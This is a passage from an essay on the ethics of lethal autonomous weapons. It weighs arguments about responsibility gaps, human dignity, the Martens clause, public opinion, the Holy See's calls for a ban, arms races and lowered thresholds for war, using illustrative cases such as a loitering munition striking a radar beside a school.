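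Sparrow's opening premise is also open to challenge. Suppose again that a machine would make half as many unlawful attacks as soldiers. On this premise, the soldiers are preferable if a court could try them, but people living near the fighting would presumably prefer the machine. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, insists that the burden of killing must stay with human beings, but argues that a commander who refuses AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm may also have dirty hands. The premise is more persuasive where the machine's advantage is small or unproven.

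### What a court would have to prove

Amoroso and Tamburrini make a legal version of the argument that does not depend on the machine having reasons of its own. A war crime has a mental element, so the prosecution must show that the accused intended the prohibited act or knew that it would happen. A commander whose weapon did something unexpected may have had neither intent nor knowledge.

They acknowledge that some cases are easy. A commander is guilty if they ordered someone to program the weapon to commit crimes, or if they sent it somewhere it was not designed for and where it was likely to commit them. The strike on Zaporizhzhia may be one of these cases, because a court could examine what the people who launched the drones knew without determining what the software selected.

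Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Article 30 of the International Criminal Court's statute, which sets the general rule on the mental element of crimes, does not include it, and lawyers dispute whether it is enough for criminal liability under customary law. This matters greatly for autonomous weapons, because the typical commander will know that the weapon sometimes errs but not that it is about to.

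Responsibility can also be spread too thinly. In an example from Amoroso and Tamburrini, tests show that a drone fails to recognise certain civilian buildings in 5% of cases. The manufacturer falsifies the figure to 0.5% to win the contract. The defence secretary leaves out the failure rate and advises great caution near civilian objects. A commander interprets that advice loosely and sends the drone over a sparsely populated area, where it bombs a hospital. Everyone in the chain behaved badly, but Amoroso and Tamburrini think it would be unfair to convict any of them of a war crime. They are probably right, though the problem has little to do with autonomy. A manufacturer could falsify the test results of a guided bomb in the same way, and could go to prison for fraud in either case.

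### A radar beside a school

Amoroso and Tamburrini mention that an enemy might move a radar from an empty area to one near a school or hospital while a loitering weapon is in the air. The following invented case adds detail to this scenario.

At nine in the morning a commander sends a Harpy-like weapon to search an area 20 km across for up to six hours. The latest photographs show a mobile radar on a hill, 4 km from the only village. At eleven the radar's crew tows it down to the village and parks it beside the school. At one o'clock they switch the radar on. The weapon dives, destroys the radar and kills eleven pupils.

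| Person | Knew at launch | Did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Where the radar was that morning, and that the weapon detects nothing but radar | That the radar would move to the school |
| Operator | The order, the search area and the flight time | Anything after launch, because the weapon has no radio link |
| Programmer | That the weapon cannot detect civilians, which the manual states | Where the army would use it |
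| Reviewing lawyer | That it worked in open country, so the approval covers "areas without concentrations of civilians" | That a commander would think one village acceptable |

The weapon worked as designed, and the radar was a lawful target even beside the school. The legal questions are about proportionality and precaution. The International Criminal Court could convict the commander of a disproportionate attack only with proof that the commander knew the harm would be clearly excessive, and there is no such proof here. The operator had nothing to see, the programmer gave a warning, and the lawyer set a limit, though a vague one. The enemy officer who parked the radar there may be guilty of using the children as a shield, but the attacker still had a duty to take precautions.

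If the commander in the same case had an intelligence report that the crew moves every two hours and often stops in the village, the deaths would be bad luck but no surprise, and most people would hold the commander responsible for them. A court might still acquit if the law requires knowledge and the commander knew only of a risk. That gap comes from the criminal law, and it would be the same if the commander had fired an ordinary missile at a position reported two hours earlier.

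A pilot in the weapon's place who honestly failed to notice the school would not be a war criminal either. A pilot who noticed it would probably hold fire, and one who attacked anyway could stand trial. Replacing the pilot with a machine therefore prevents a conviction only in the last of these situations, which is presumably the rarest. But it always removes a person who could have seen the school and called off the attack, so the radar case is a better argument for preventing such deaths than for punishing them.

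### Burri and Himmelreich on the commander

The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks the worry about responsibility is misplaced. In *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?* (2018), she examines four arguments that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves and finds none convincing. She holds that a weapon does not need sophisticated moral reasoning if a conscientious commander uses it "only in contexts where they are able to identify sufficient conditions" for permissible killing. A commander who cannot identify such conditions should not launch, and one who launches anyway is responsible for the result. In the radar case, the commander could have met this standard by setting a search area that excluded the village, or a flight time too short for the crew to pack up and move.

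Burri treats the programmer similarly. A programmer who hides the fact that the software is unpredictable is reckless, and answers for the harm even if nobody could have foreseen the particular error. Arandjelović, who supports these weapons even more strongly than Burri does, objects in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’* that the puzzle was about harm nobody could foresee, and this programmer did foresee it in the relevant sense. The objection is fair, but Burri's example still narrows the gap. If the programmer discloses the problem, the commander knows about it, and if not, the programmer is at fault. This leaves a gap only for errors that nobody knew about and no reasonable test would have found.

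Burri also doubts that the machine is beyond blame. She asks why a machine with goals of its own wouldn't suffer when they were thwarted, and adds that people hold wrongdoers to account in ways other than making them suffer. Arandjelović replies that the alternatives, such as apology and remorse, also require a being that can feel. For the weapons in use today, his argument is stronger.

Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that Burri's standard assumes the commander can judge what the weapon will do in each situation. Commanders often cannot do this in a cluttered setting, where soldiers, civilians and other machines keep moving. Burri could reply that the commander should then not use the weapon, so the two sides disagree less about the ethics than they seem to. They disagree mostly about what happens when a commander uses it anyway. Burri has shown that such a commander is blameworthy, but not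 that a court could convict them.

Johannes Himmelreich, another philosopher, attacks the claim that commanders lack control. In the definition that Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, a person has "robust tracking control" over whether an outcome occurs if there is an order the person can give that meets two conditions:

- If the person gave the order, the outcome would occur, in all relevantly similar situations.
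- If the person did not give the order, the outcome would not occur, in all relevantly similar situations.

The commander's order fails the first condition for the outcome "the weapon strikes a radar beside the school", because in many similar situations the radar stays on the hill. But people in the search area face a risk of attack from this weapon whenever the commander gives the order and, if nobody else is sending such weapons, only then. The commander therefore controls the risk without controlling the particular strike. Himmelreich thinks this is enough control for the commander to be answerable for taking the risk.

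Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that commanders can claim this kind of control only if they are confident that the real battlefield resembles the one they expect. The messier the battlefield, the less confident they can be. If the weapon then makes a bizarre error, commanders can plausibly plead ignorance.

This reply confuses having control with knowing that one has it. Himmelreich's conditions do not mention knowledge, and a commander who has no idea what a weapon will do in a crowded town still controls whether the town is exposed to it. Not knowing what the weapon will do is a reason not to launch it, and so a poor excuse. But the reply is a sound objection to convicting the commander, because criminal liability depends on what the commander knew.

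Suppose a general approves 200 such flights, each with a 2% chance of hitting a radar that has moved next to civilians. The officer who orders any one flight can truthfully say that it probably won't hit such a radar, but the general should expect about four of these strikes and can be 98% sure of at least one. Morally, the general is like someone who knows that a bad strike will happen. The legal position is less clear, because a general who approves a long artillery campaign also knows that some shells will kill civilians, and the law allows this if the expected harm is not excessive.

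Sparrow also asked for more than responsibility for a risk. If officers are responsible only for the risk, two who order identical flights are answerable for the same thing, even if one weapon hits a school and the other returns. The parents could learn who sent the weapon and why the officer thought the risk acceptable, but no one could tell them the reason for striking beside the school at one o'clock, because no person decided to do that.

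### Sharing the blame, or making the state pay

Miller (2025) would prohibit weapons that no human can override, but argues that they create no gap in moral responsibility. Politicians and commanders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does, as are designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information. Miller accepts that there may still be a gap in legal responsibility.

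Under his theory of collective responsibility, each person who knowingly contributes to a joint action with a shared goal is individually responsible for the outcome, together with the others. He does not blame the army as an entity separate from its members. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts study the drone video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. All of them are responsible for the killing, not merely for their own part in it.

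Miller's idea of joint action fits the commander and the operator in the radar case, who both wanted to destroy that radar. It fits the programmer less well, because the programmer wrote the code years earlier and did not share the aim of attacking anything on that hill. Miller can still hold the programmer responsible, but more because of what the programmer knew than because of the joint action.

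Miller's more practical proposal is for institutions to close gaps by redesigning jobs. An army could, for example, make one named officer responsible for confirming every half hour that a search area is still free of civilians. If nobody checked, it would be clear who had failed. He also suggests that courts could hold a unit criminally liable for very bad outcomes, counting only culpable people as part of the unit and punishing commanders more severely than their subordinates. Armies could create such jobs now, but criminal liability for units would need new law, and "should have known" is a lower standard than war-crimes law usually applies.

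Under strict liability, a state that uses autonomous weapons would have to pay for the harm they do to civilians, whether or not anyone was at fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini associate this proposal with the American lawyer Rebecca Crootof and her article on "war torts". The parents of the eleven pupils would receive compensation without having to prove what the commander had read that morning. States would also have a financial reason to buy weapons less likely to harm civilians.

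Amoroso and Tamburrini object to compensation only when it is treated as a substitute for trials. State responsibility mainly repairs damage, while criminal law punishes individuals and declares that what they did was wrong. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote the Nuremberg tribunal, which held that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". They also doubt that payments could deter crimes as well as prison can. A rich state might well treat the payments as part of the cost of the war.

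They are right that money cannot replace the punishment of a guilty person. But in the original radar case nobody had a guilty mind, so it is not obvious that anyone should be punished, and compensation may be most of what justice requires. Their objection is much stronger if the commander had read the report about the village, because a state could then pay the families and leave a reckless officer in charge of the next flight.

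### Shells, subordinates and scapegoats

Armies already use unpredictable weapons, and commanders already answer for people they do not fully control. If neither practice creates an intolerable gap in responsibility, it is fair to ask why an autonomous weapon would.

Artillery shells scatter around a point that somebody chose, and gunners know roughly how far they will stray. The shells also usually land within a minute or two of firing, whereas a weapon that searches for six hours can attack something that was not there when it took off. This difference is one of degree, so the argument from responsibility is weak against a weapon that searches a small area for ten minutes and much stronger against one that roams a district all day.

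Schulzke (2013) favours the comparison with subordinates, and argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military hierarchy already divides responsibility between levels. If autonomous weapons operate within it, their creators and their military and civilian superiors can answer for what the weapons do. But when a soldier commits a massacre, the soldier is guilty, and the commander may also be guilty for failing to prevent or punish it. A machine cannot be guilty, so only the commander's share is left. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that command responsibility, the doctrine under which commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes, requires effective control over the subordinate, which a commander hardly has over a machine that acts without supervision or faster than anyone can intervene.

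Still, the law can be stricter with commanders than with others. Under command responsibility, they can be guilty because they should have known what their troops were doing, even if they did not. States could create a similar offence of launching an autonomous weapon without adequate checks. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, a post on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, recounts the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of existing doctrines that might also fill the gap. Taken alone, the legal argument supports changing the criminal law at least as well as it supports banning the weapon. It would support a ban better if states refused to change the law, which is quite possible because their own officers would be the defendants.

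In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, even without any other causal link to it. This weakens Sparrow's objection about unfairness, because the person volunteers. The arrangement might work for a minister who promises to explain every death and to resign if the weapons go wrong. But it cannot make anyone guilty of a war crime, because that requires a guilty mind, which a person does not acquire by accepting responsibility in advance.

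Involuntary versions are more worrying. Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to ensure that someone can answer for each attack, but an army could nominally meet this requirement by having a corporal press a button to approve each strike. Suppose the weapon in the radar case had a radio link, and the corporal had ten seconds to approve the strike on a screen that showed only the radar signal. The corporal would have known no more about the school than the commander did, but would be the natural person to blame for having pressed the button. Sparrow raised a version of this problem in 2007, when he asked whether a fighter pilot is responsible for trusting a computer that mislabels friend and foe.

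Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that supervising decisions made at superhuman speed gives only an illusion of control. A fair test is whether the person had the information, the time and the authority to stop the attack. A corporal with a live picture of the playground, a minute to look at it and permission to refuse would pass this test, and could reasonably be blamed for the deaths. Supervision of this kind would probably also lead to fewer deaths.

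## Does being killed by a machine's decision violate human dignity?

Many people would object to letting an autonomous weapon target human beings even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers do and a named officer was accountable for everything it hit. They usually appeal to dignity, the worth that people have simply because they are people, which enemy soldiers have as much as civilians do. Amoroso and Tamburrini record that Germany and the Holy See pressed this objection especially hard at the Geneva talks. The philosophers who developed it disagree about what exactly is wrong, so a reply to one version may not work against the others.

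### Asaro: a person must judge each killing

Peter Asaro published the first version in 2012. As Amoroso and Tamburrini reconstruct it, the argument is about the killer's duty:

1. Killing someone is justifiable only if it is not arbitrary.
2. It is arbitrary unless it rests on a "considered and informed decision".
3. Only human beings can make such a decision, because only they fully appreciate what a life is worth and what its loss means.
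4. When an autonomous weapon selects and kills someone, no human being has made that decision.
5. The killing is therefore arbitrary, and neither law nor morality permits it.

The fourth step of Asaro's argument is the easiest to attack. A commander who launches the weapon may have thought hard about the area, the type of target and the time, but has not judged that each person it kills is an enemy fighter. An artillery crew shelling a trench does not judge each soldier in it either. If Asaro requires a separate judgement for each death, he condemns much of ordinary warfare. A careful launch might satisfy him if he accepts a judgement about a group.

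Asaro's defenders can answer that somebody looked at the trench and concluded that the people in it were enemy soldiers. When a drone searches a district for people to attack, nobody has made that judgment about any particular person, because people have decided only which sensor readings will be taken to identify a soldier.

| Attack | What a person decides | Has a person judged these targets to be enemies? | Until when can a person relent? |
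|---|---|---|---|
| Sniper's shot | The individual | Yes | The shot |
| Shelling of an observed trench | Place and time | Yes, as a group | Firing |
| Cruise missile at fixed coordinates | Place and time | Yes, as a group | Usually launch |
| Anti-personnel mine | Place | No | Laying the mine |
| Drone hunting soldiers without a radio link | Area, time limit and type of target | No | Launch |

By this measure, the drone is closer to the mine than to the missile. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but mainly because the mines maim civilians, so the ban is weak evidence that people object to arbitrary selection itself. Unlike a mine, the drone can also be designed to distinguish a soldier from a child.

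Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that arguments from dignity cover only lethal uses, not attacks on empty installations or other machines. The Harpy is a borderline case because it targets radars but may kill their crews. Still, an enemy radar marks its operators as military about as well as a uniform would, so a commander can reasonably judge them in advance as a group. Asaro's objection is much more serious when the software has to work out who is a fighter from how people look or behave.

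### Heyns: the victim must be able to appeal to someone

Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur whose 2013 report set the terms of the debate, argued from the victim's side. Drawing on Kant's idea of dignity, he held that people have a right to be treated as "complete and unique human beings", above all when their lives are at stake. A machine can apply only rules that somebody wrote beforehand or that it derived from past data. Its victims cannot appeal to the humanity of the person on the other side, because no person is there, and Heyns argued that they lose hope as well.

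If a soldier in a trench looks up at a drone, drops his rifle and presses his palms together, a human operator who is watching may relent. If the drone is autonomous, he survives only if its software recognizes the gesture. Better software could solve this case, since he is surrendering and the law already protects him. But it would not help a soldier who keeps his rifle but looks about seventeen and is plainly terrified. The law allows an enemy to kill him, though a human operator might choose to spare him.

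This possibility of mercy affects the number of deaths as well as their moral character. The lawyer Robin Geiss, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, warned that machines that always use as much force as the law allows may kill people whom soldiers would have spared. Comparisons of error rates don't count these deaths, because killing a lawful target is not an error. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that replacing soldiers with machines prevents 20 unlawful killings but leads to the deaths of 30 lawful targets whom the soldiers would have let go. Total deaths then rise by ten, even though fewer killings are unlawful. An army would fairly object that some of those 30 would be shooting at its troops the next day, but this is an argument about military advantage, not humane conduct.

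The usual objection to Heyns is that artillery and missiles give their victims nobody to appeal to either. In *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a contributor to the Red Cross (ICRC) blog objects that whoever authorises an autonomous attack never has to face the killing. The same is true of a gunner 20 km behind the front. In *Are autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016), the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that the concept of dignity can single out these weapons, since an attack by a crewed aircraft may be just as terrible for the victims.

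Heyns's version also applies less well to war than it seems to. The article that Amoroso and Tamburrini cite for it is about policing. Police may kill only as an exception, and a suspect should normally have a chance to surrender, so a machine that cannot respond to an appeal deprives the suspect of something he or she is entitled to. But the laws of war let a soldier kill an enemy who is asleep. If sleeping soldiers have no right to plead for their lives, it is hard to see how autonomous weapons could violate such a right in general. The argument still gives a good reason to prefer weapons that leave room for mercy, wherever such weapons would suffice.

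### Sparrow: even enemies owe each other respect

Robert Sparrow's 2007 argument was about responsibility, but in *Robots and respect* (2016) he turned to the relationship between the killer and the killed. He conceded that machines might distinguish military from civilian targets more reliably than people do in restricted settings, such as undersea warfare or combat against tanks and aircraft in a defined area. He wanted to explain why many people would find killing by robot disturbing even in those settings.

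Sparrow took his main premise from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever one intentionally does to another person "must be aimed at him as a subject". The victim should be able to recognise the attitude behind the act and see that it is directed at him. On this view, the duty of distinction does more than limit deaths, because a soldier who holds fire on seeing that someone is a medic acknowledges something about that person. If a machine makes the choice, nobody acknowledges the person, and Sparrow thinks the absence of any human intention to kill them is itself deeply disrespectful.

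Sparrow then raised the most damaging objection himself. The argument treats the robot as the killer, but the robot may be only a means by which an officer kills. In that case, the relationship is between the officer and the victims, and it can exist even if the officer does not know who they are. A missile officer who fires at coordinates 1,000 km away rarely knows who the victims will be. People who lay mines cannot know even in principle, because the victims are not determined until someone steps on a mine. Sparrow concluded that the argument in its strongest form fails for weapons without agency, which he expected to include at least some of those then in development.

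The comparison can also count against existing weapons. Sparrow notes that many people are already uneasy about mines and anonymous long-range killing, and that thinking about robots may make them more so. He also points out that the more supporters of autonomous weapons praise a machine's ability to make complex decisions without help, the harder it is for them to maintain that it merely carries out somebody else's intention.

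Using an autonomous weapon may be disrespectful even if the weapon is a mere tool. A lion that kills a hiker does not insult him, because lions can neither respect nor disrespect anyone, and the same is presumably true of the weapons now in use. But a man who releases a hungry lion in a village wrongs the people it kills, and he cannot excuse himself by saying that the lion chose them.

Sparrow thinks that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates that person's dignity because of what the choice expresses. Mutilating a dead enemy is a war crime because it shows contempt, even though the dead man does not suffer. Societies differ over what counts as mutilation, but the duty to respect the dead is much less open to revision. He argues that most people likewise see sending a robot to kill someone as treating that person like vermin, and that this shared understanding is enough to make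 it disrespectful.

Supporters reply that a Hellfire missile kills the same way whether it comes from a robot, a remotely piloted drone or a helicopter. Sparrow answers that the officer launched a robot, not a missile, so the robot is the weapon to judge. He is right, but this does not establish that the officer acted with contempt. An officer might choose the robot because it is less likely to hit the school next door, and most people who knew this would probably see the choice as showing concern for others. Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes the case much weaker than critics might like, though he believes it can still support a treaty. This reliance also means that the case could weaken if people got used to the weapons.

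### Killing for no reason at all

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make two arguments against leaving the decision to kill to machines, which Madock (2024) summarises in *Robot warfare*. They argue first that moral judgement can't be reduced to a code, and that machines can only follow codes. Second, they argue that even if it could be, a machine would still not act for the right reasons, because it doesn't act for reasons at all.

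The first argument has become weaker over time. Engineers no longer have to write out the rules, since systems learn from examples, and current AI can discuss a moral dilemma in detail. People disagree about whether this amounts to moral judgement, but the difficulty of writing morality down as code no longer settles the question.

The second argument does not depend on how capable the machine is. Purves and his colleagues illustrate it with a racist who enlists because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, and who then shoots only lawful targets. He breaks no rule, yet an army that knew his motives would have a reason not to send him. The example supports the view that reasons matter in killing, but it applies poorly to machines. The racist is disturbing because his reasons are vile and because he might stop obeying the rules when nobody is watching, whereas a machine has no hatred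 to act on. A closer comparison is a soldier who feels nothing and kills because he is ordered to, and people are likely to be less sure that an army must keep him at home.

Supporters can also say that a rifle has no reasons, and that only the shooter's reasons matter. But a rifle, unlike an autonomous weapon, does not select anybody. So this argument, like Asaro's, depends on whether a person has to judge that this individual may be killed.

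Madock, a philosopher at the University of Florida, rejects the arguments from respect and from reasons, along with Sparrow's argument from responsibility. He imagines an ideal war in which countries agree to let robots fight robots, in a zone without civilians, and to accept the result as they would that of a duel. No one dies in this war, yet Madock says these theories would still forbid the robots, and that any theory with this consequence must be wrong. He calls such wars fanciful and does not recommend them. He hopes to push other philosophers to find out what is really wrong with the weapons.

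His example does not work against the dignity argument, because that argument is about how people may be killed, and in his example nobody is killed. A small change makes the example a much stronger objection. Suppose the robot war would kill ten soldiers who had stayed behind to repair the machines, and an ordinary war over the same dispute would kill 10,000. Few people would choose the ordinary war so that humans would do the killing.

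### Dignity against lives saved

The example suggests that dignity can be outweighed, at least by a very large difference in deaths. In realistic cases the difference is smaller, and the people who benefit are not the ones whose dignity is affronted. If an accurate machine replaces soldiers, the civilians it spares benefit, while the affront is mainly to the enemy fighters it lawfully kills. Human soldiers would have killed many of those fighters anyway. It seems hard to justify a civilian's death to her family on the grounds that it allowed enemy soldiers to be killed more respectfully.

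Someone who regards dignity as an absolute limit will not accept this kind of weighing. Amoroso and Tamburrini also put duties to victims ahead of expected results. Sparrow objects to comparing machines with soldiers in the first place. Like Amoroso and Tamburrini, he denies that careless soldiers can excuse themselves by pointing to others who are worse, but he sets a higher standard. In his view, the standard should arguably be perfection because innocent lives are at stake, and any soldier could in principle meet it by never targeting civilians and never using excessive force. This is a good answer to the soldier, but it is less helpful to a commander who must send either soldiers or machines, knowing that both will kill some people wrongly.

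Supporters sometimes appeal to the wishes of the people at risk. Brian Williams has argued that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow replies that such a preference is hardly consent, because an army that offers people a choice between two dangers is coercing them. This reply is convincing if the army has no right to be there. If the attack is justified on other grounds, the civilians' preference should count for a lot, and it would be odd to overrule it in the name of their dignity.

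Armies can often avoid choosing between dignity and saving civilian lives by having a person approve the machine's targets, which puts a human judgement behind each death. Dignity is a reason to keep that person even if the check catches few errors. The choice is harder when jamming or the speed of combat makes human approval impossible. In those cases, a large and well-tested saving in civilian lives should probably outweigh dignity, but a small or merely promised one should not.

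### The Martens clause and public opinion

Opponents of autonomous weapons can also base a legal case for prohibition on moral unease, using the Martens clause, which the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens introduced at the Hague peace conference of 1899. In the version that states adopted in 1977, people not covered by a specific treaty rule are still protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Austria, Brazil, Ecuador and Mexico invoked the clause against autonomous weapons in Geneva between 2014 and 2016, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini.

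Lawyers disagree about the legal force of the Martens Clause. On a cautious reading, it means that an act is not permitted merely because no treaty bans it, and it may help courts interpret vague rules. On a bolder reading, a weapon is unlawful if it offends the public conscience, even if it breaks no other rule. Military powers have little reason to accept the bolder reading, because it would let public opinion outlaw weapons they had never agreed to give up.

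Both the appeal to the dictates of public conscience and Sparrow's appeal to shared conventions need evidence of what people think. Simple polls favour the critics. In *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the political scientist Charli Carpenter reported that 55% of 1,000 Americans opposed the weapons and 26% supported them. Ipsos polled people in 28 countries at the end of 2020 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and found 61% opposed and 21% in favour. Two-thirds of the opponents agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill.

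Ipsos told respondents that the weapons select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike the drones then in use, but not how accurate they were, so many may have pictured a machine that shoots the wrong people. Experiments can separate these worries by giving different groups different information. Michael Horowitz did this with Americans in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Respondents were much more willing to use the weapons if this would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them if other countries or armed groups were doing so.

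Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka directly tested how accuracy affects attitudes in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), also with a large American sample. Attitudes depended strongly on whether respondents believed the machine was more or less prone to error than a human-controlled weapon. The researchers found only limited evidence that people who worried about dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons.

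This weakens the case for basing a ban on polls, because much of the opposition seems to depend on a belief about accuracy that tests could one day overturn. People may still think killing by machine is undignified but prefer it to more dead civilians. An experimenter can also stipulate a level of accuracy that an army can't promise in a real war. All four surveys predate the deaths at Zaporizhzhia, and the two experiments included only Americans, whose country is more likely to own such weapons than to be attacked with them. Any account of the public conscience should include the views of people who are likely to be targets.

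### The Holy See

The Vatican has objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity for longer than almost any government. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi told the Geneva meeting in 2014 that the weapons had a "huge deficit" that obeying the laws of war could not fix (Vatican Radio, *Archbishop Tomasi*, 2014). Ten years later his successor, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, said that machines produce only algorithmic choices, whereas a decision also takes values and duties into account (Vatican News, 2024). Purves and his colleagues similarly argue that machines do not act for reasons.

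Pope Leo XIV addressed the subject in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, released on 25 May 2026. He wrote that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation, for it involves conscience" (quoted by the American bishops' conference, the USCCB). *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October he urged governments to ban lethal autonomous weapons and said that machines are "tools, not persons". Sparrow's concession raises a problem for this argument, because if the weapon is only a tool, the killing is done by the officer who uses it, and the officer has a conscience. The Pope's position therefore needs something like Asaro's premise that a decision to launch is not yet a decision to kill a particular person.

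The Holy See set out its case most fully in a working paper for the CCW review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Payne's *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference* quotes the paper as saying that decisions about life and death "must remain under effective, self-aware and responsible human control". The Holy See also argued that the weapons reduce their victims to data and distance those who decide from the human consequences. RIIAL's *Santa Sede*, a reprint of the Vatican's own summary, adds that the Holy See considers the laws of war indispensable but insufficient, because they do not settle the prior question of whether anyone may delegate lethal force. On that question, the Holy See appealed to the Martens clause.

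The dignity argument requires human control to keep working when communications fail. Supervision does not count as control if events move too fast for a person to refuse an attack. In Ukraine, where jamming constantly cuts the link between drone and operator, these requirements would rule out many attacks that a drone could otherwise finish alone.

The Holy See asked for a moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons. According to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it also wants an explicit ban on any such weapon that targets people, or that "can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". The ban on targeting people follows directly from the argument about dignity. The ban based on accidental casualties is about safety, and it could cover a Harpy over farmland as well as a drone that targets soldiers, depending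 on how likely a casualty must be to count as "expected".

The Holy See's Geneva paper leaves open whether war can be just. That same week, Cardinal Michael Czerny said that the Pope considers just war theory superseded, but InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) notes that the paper does not dispute the right to armed defence. A government can therefore accept the Holy See's argument about machines without sharing its wider doubts about war.

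## Effects on war and peace, and how Tamburrini combines duties with results

An autonomous weapon could help to start a war even if it destroys only another robot or an empty radar station and so affronts nobody's dignity. Tamburrini brought such effects into the case for a ban in 2016, when he contrasted wide consequentialism, which includes effects on peace and security, with narrow consequentialism, which is limited to effects on the battlefield.

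Amoroso and Tamburrini compare two rules for all states, one permitting autonomous weapons and the other prohibiting them. A weapon can benefit each army that buys it and still leave everyone worse off once all armies have it, so its benefits in individual attacks do not settle which rule is better.

The narrow argument for permitting the weapons runs roughly as follows:

1. The weapons will aim more accurately than soldiers and hold fire more often.
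2. Fewer soldiers and civilians will therefore die in a given battle.
3. Nothing important will change outside the battle.
4. States should therefore permit the weapons.

The first step is Arkin's hope. Tamburrini mainly attacks the third, which supporters seldom state. Erich Riesen is an exception, since he openly sets aside arms races and the balance of military power in his essay on the Blog of the APA. That is fair if he wants only to show that there are moral reasons to develop the weapons, but it doesn't settle which of the two rules to choose. If the weapons halved the deaths in each war but tripled the number of wars, total deaths would rise by half.

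The third step may fail even within a single war. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke points out that theories of war assume fighting brings serious losses, and that if machines are lost instead of soldiers, an enemy may look for new ways to inflict serious harm. The civilians of the country that sent the machines are an obvious target.

### Arms races

Suppose each of two rival states would most like to be the only one with autonomous weapons. Its second choice is that neither state has them, its third is that both do, and its last is that only its rival does. Each state then does better by building the weapons whatever the other does, so both build them and end up with their third choice. If both obeyed a ban, they would get their second choice instead.

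Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, collects official statements consistent with this view. A US commission expected AI in "every facet of warfighting", China's 2017 plan called for embedding it quickly in national defence, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The war in Ukraine is better evidence about autonomous weapons, since these statements concern military AI in general. Jamming made onboard targeting valuable to both armies, and both have since moved from last-mile guidance towards drones that pick their own targets. But that race grew out of a war already under way, so it does not show that the weapons make war more likely.

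Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, warn that AI researchers could also lose the free exchange of ideas. The same work on computer vision can serve a delivery robot or a drone, so governments racing to build autonomous weapons have a reason to keep it secret.

The harder problem for Tamburrini is verification, because a ban ends an arms race only if each side can check on the other. Inspectors can count missile silos, but software may be the only difference between a drone that chooses its own target and one that needs an operator to choose it. If cheating is easy to hide, both rivals still have a reason to build the weapons, and a state that keeps its word while its rival cheats gets the worst outcome. A ban could still help by making large stockpiles and open sales illegal, since those are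 harder to conceal than a change in software.

### Cheaper decisions to go to war

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that voters and parliaments restrain democratic governments from using force partly because they fear that soldiers will die. If robots fight instead, voters care less, legislators ask fewer questions, and governments use force more often. Some of those uses will break the UN Charter. Austria made the same point in Geneva in 2014, and China, which could build the weapons itself, voiced a similar concern in 2016.

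Their main example is Syria in 2013, when the American and British governments dropped plans to attack Bashar al-Assad's forces after public and parliamentary opposition. The case shows that opposition can stop an attack, but it fits poorly with the idea that fear of losing soldiers drives that opposition. The two governments were planning limited strikes from the air and sea, which would have put few of their own people at risk.

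An example with invented numbers shows how robots could make war more attractive, and when they would not. A government values victory at 100 and thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, so war is worth 60 before counting casualties. If it counts its expected casualties as a loss of 70, it stays at peace. Robots that reduce this loss to 40 make war attractive. But if the enemy also has robots, and they lower the government's chance of victory to 30%, war is worth only 30, less than the expected loss of 40, and the government stays at peace. The argument is therefore strongest when a rich state faces an enemy without such weapons. Between well-matched armies, the machines may not save many soldiers. Both sides in Ukraine use drones by the million, and the war has still killed very many soldiers.

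Research on remotely piloted drones gives some support to the idea that safer weapons make force more attractive. *Prone to Drone* reports a series of experiments in which people saw drones as less risky than ground troops and were more willing to support military force as a result. Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, told a London conference that drones could "lower the threshold" for lethal force, according to the campaign group Drone Wars in *Drones do ‘lower threshold for use of lethal force’ academic study finds*. McChrystal had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger, but he was giving an opinion, and what people support in a survey can differ considerably from what a government does.

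After the first shot, losing a drone may be less likely to provoke retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and a US Air Force reserve officer, ran wargames in which senior officers had to respond to the loss of an aircraft. No team proposed a retaliatory strike when the aircraft was a drone, but every team did when it had a crew, according to Boston University's Pardee School, in *The Remote Revolution*. One player explained, "If they shot our service members, we retaliate."

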